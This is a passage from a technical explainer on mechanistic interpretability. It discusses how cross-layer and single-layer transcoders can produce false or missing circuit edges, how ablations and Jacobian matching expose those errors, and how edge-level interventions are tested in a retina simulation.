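So the cross-layer transcoder replaces a two-step computation with two one-step edges, one of them false, and misses a true edge. Yet it reproduces the output of both layers perfectly, so its error nodes would all be zero and it would get the maximum completeness and replacement scores, as defined by Ameisen and colleagues. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a new way of training these transcoders, uses the same two scores to evaluate circuits. It also cites the finding by Ameisen and colleagues that cross-layer transcoders give sparser and more interpretable circuits than per-layer ones, but in the Boolean network the graph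 is simpler because a real step is missing.

We can expose the error by changing an intermediate value, whereas changing an input would seem to confirm the false edge, because the answer does depend on the inputs. Let a and c be 1 and b and d be −1, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If we set $e$ to 0 and leave the inputs alone, $i$ falls to 0. According to the cross-layer graph, $i$ should stay at 1, because the graph has no edge from $e$ to $i$.

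### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

A transcoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. It doesn't reward using the same steps as the network. A feature in an early layer that is already active can produce a later layer's output as well, and the penalty for this is small. The usual penalty for a cross-layer feature grows with the length of its decoder vectors joined end to end:

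$$\|d\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\ell} \|d^{\,\ell}\|^2}$$

If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length 1.41, while the vectors of two separate features would have lengths that add up to 2. For 16 layers, the figures are 4 and 16. Some transcoders instead limit how many features can be active at once and ignore decoder length, so writing to more layers adds no penalty.

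A lookup table needs many features, but the penalty applies only to those active on a given input, so the main limit is the size of the dictionary. A table for the Boolean network needs four features, one for each true input. If the network combined ten XORs instead of two, it would have 1,024 true inputs, and the table would need as many features. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be impractical for a language model, whose inputs are far more varied.

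Skipping layers is sometimes reasonable, because several layers can strengthen the same feature together. A single cross-layer feature then describes them well, which was the original reason for using cross-layer transcoders. Skipping is a mistake when a later layer turns what an earlier layer wrote into something different. To tell these cases apart, the researchers propose cutting the connection between the two layers. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce each other, and break if the second layer depends on the first, as it does in the Boolean network.

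Their preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature is penalised fully for every layer it writes to. They had not tested this, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This informal result suggests that the joined length may not be the only cause. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long shortcuts but still allow short ones.

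### Counting edges after hiding a neuron

The Boolean network is small enough that we can hide neurons and track how its edges change. It has 12 connections, eight from the inputs to the first layer and four from there to the answer. The table shows the graph that remains when we remove neurons from the list of nodes and join their inputs directly to their outputs.

| Hidden neurons | Edges in the graph | Edges that match a real connection | Edges that stand for a hidden route |
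|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| $e$ | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| $e$ and $f$ | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With $e$ and $f$ hidden, the edges from $a$ and $b$ to the answer $i$ pass a test that holds every other visible neuron fixed. If $g$ is fixed at 1 and $h$ at 0, changing $a$ can change $i$, and the experimenter can't distinguish these two edges from the six real ones. If $g$ and $h are both fixed at 0, changing $a$ has no effect on $i$, and the two edges disappear. The number of apparent errors depends on the values at which the visible neurons are fixed as well as on which neurons are hidden.

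### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer version.

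For several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, they also measured how much each layer's features contributed to the top answer. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative share rose steadily with depth, while with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. Both results fit the shortcut explanation, but a transcoder that correctly merged repeated features would also move them towards the layer where they first appear. The two transcoders for Gemma came from different projects, so other differences in training could also have affected the results.

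Their closest case study concerns the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contained one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Steering against these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", with a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

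The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Its features for "sell" received most of their input from the first two layers, which suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The per-layer graph suggested that the model relied heavily on general grammar and used memory to make a correction. The steering results support a grammatical step, but they don't establish that every edge in the per-layer graph is real. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer graph could contain invented steps and that the cross-layer graph could be correct in this case.

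One reader objected that a single layer could compute the Boolean function, so it was unclear why the missing step mattered. The researchers replied that the network actually uses two steps, and that a transcoder is supposed to explain how the network reaches its answer. The same reader thought the licence example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the training encourages such omissions, and that they were working on further cases.

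Another reader cared about false circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The Boolean network does behave differently on such inputs. If a is 2, b is −1 and c and d are both 1, it outputs 1 even though c equals d, and a table fitted to the 16 normal inputs would not necessarily do the same. The researchers liked the idea but considered it too weak as a definition, because two models can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. Ablating $e$ is the better test of an edge, because an edge is a claim about what happens when we change one component and leave the rest alone.

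### A false mechanism within one layer

A transcoder can invent connections even when it replaces only one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a layer that returns the absolute value of each input:

$$y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

Each output depends on one input only. On random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. The transcoder now learned a feature that recognises $p$ and writes $p$ as its output:

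$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder had memorised $p$, although the layer it was trained to imitate does not treat $p$ differently from other inputs. Memorising $p$ takes one active feature, while the correct solution takes three. Olah found that whether such a feature forms depends on how often $p$ is repeated and how strongly training favours sparsity. The result was marginal when $p$ made up 5% of the data.

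The memorised feature creates false edges between coordinates. When $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and no other feature is active, the transcoder's output at $p$ is correct. If we lower the second input from 1 to 0.5, the real layer lowers only the second output, giving $(1, 0.5, 1)$. The transcoder gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, as if the second input affected all three outputs. Six of the nine connections this feature creates among the first three coordinates do not exist in the layer.

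Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs, by penalising the difference between their Jacobians, the matrices of slopes from every input to every output:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Comparing the slopes along random directions makes the computation practical. In the example, this method removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its slopes, and that an exact match may be undesirable in real models, where neurons represent several features at once. He describes the note as very preliminary.

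The same idea should reveal the shortcut in the Boolean network if researchers apply it layer by layer. When $i$ is 1, the real second layer responds to small changes in $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, but a transcoder without second-layer features doesn't. Comparing only the slopes from the original inputs to the final answer could miss this, because those slopes combine the effects of all routes.

### When the edges themselves are hidden

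The connections in the networks above are fixed. In *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models*, Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) consider systems in which a hidden context determines both which edges exist and what they do. In the retina, for example, a cell's type influences which cells it connects to and how it responds to them. An experimenter can set a cell's context, set its activity, or replace the context or activity that a single edge carries.

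Their results show which interventions are enough for which question.

| What the experimenter wants to learn | Interventions that suffice |
|---|---|
| How contexts determine edges and responses across many systems | Set contexts and activities |
| What activity an edge transmits | Set activities and replace the signal on single edges |
| How context passes along an edge | Set contexts, replace the context signal on single edges, and set activities to find which edges exist |
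| Which edges exist in one particular system | Set several activities together, repeatedly, in the same system |

The first three also require a way to measure the contexts. If the contexts are hidden and the experimenter cannot intervene on them, the same data fit many different accounts of how they produce the edges.

Setting nodes alone is also not always enough to predict the effect of intervening on an edge. Orujlu and colleagues prove this with two models of a single possible edge from A to B. Without the edge, B equals 1 with probability 0.5. In each pair of numbers, the first is for A = 0 and the second is for A = 1.

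| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the edge exists | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability that B = 1 if the edge exists | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3125, 0.6875 |
| Probability that B = 1 after setting A | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| Probability that B = 1 after also making the edge copy A, if it exists | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.90 |

Setting the value of A gives the same results in both models, because a common weak edge has the same average effect as a rare strong one. Changing the edge itself distinguishes the models. A similar ambiguity can arise in a transformer, because its attention patterns change with the prompt even though its weights are fixed. A head that transmits a strong signal on a few prompts can have the same average effect as one that transmits a weak signal on all of them, so researchers should look at individual prompts as well as the average.

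Edge interventions can also reveal structure inside unmeasured components. Orujlu and colleagues compare a system that computes $x(y+z)$ with one that computes $xy+xz$. With access to only the inputs and the output, the two systems can't be told apart. But suppose $x=2$ and $y=z=1$, and $x$ is changed to 3 on only one of its outgoing edges. The first system returns 6 because $x$ enters a single multiplication. The second returns 5 because its other multiplication still receives the old value.

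The last row of the earlier table is the most useful for neural networks. The experimenter tests whether A feeds B by changing A while holding all the other earlier nodes fixed, much as Mazaheri and colleagues do. If the same system can be tested repeatedly, and every real edge has an effect in at least one setting of the nodes, the experimenter can recover all the edges without intervening on any single edge. But the experimenter must be able to set every earlier node, so setting only the attention heads of a transformer would not be enough.

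Orujlu and colleagues tested their theory in a detailed simulation of the human retina, where they knew every cell type and synapse and could withhold them from the analysis. In one experiment, they swapped the labels of two types of bipolar cell, along with the matching synaptic properties. The firing rates before and after the swap were statistically indistinguishable, whether or not the researchers fixed a photoreceptor's voltage. This result was almost guaranteed, because the swap leaves the physical circuit essentially the same.

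A second experiment reproduced the confusion between rare and weak edges. The researchers blocked 40% of the synapses from photoreceptors to bipolar cells and strengthened the rest to keep the average drive the same. They compared the distributions of bipolar cell responses in the two retinas, using a distance that is 0 when the distributions are identical. When they fixed the voltage of one photoreceptor, the distance averaged 0.044. When they set all the working synapses to the same strength, it averaged 0.131.

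The difference agrees with the theory, but the comparison between the two kinds of intervention is not fair, because one changed a single cell and the other changed every working synapse between two layers. A weaker intervention would tend to give a smaller distance regardless of the wiring. The experiment also covered only two simulated patches of retina.

In a third experiment, they set the voltage of all the bipolar cells to each of six levels and measured the response of the ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output. The response changed from about −0.3 to +0.5 millivolts, with the transition near the simulator's built-in threshold of −45 millivolts. Setting nodes can therefore recover how one population influences another, at least when the experimenter already knows which population to set.

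These experiments compare distributions of activity and don't count false or missing edges, although the simulator contains the information to do so. An experimenter could hide the bipolar cells, fix the voltage of one photoreceptor at a time and record the ganglion cells. Signals reach the ganglion cells through the bipolar cells, so an edge drawn directly from a photoreceptor to a ganglion cell would correctly predict the result even though no such synapse exists.
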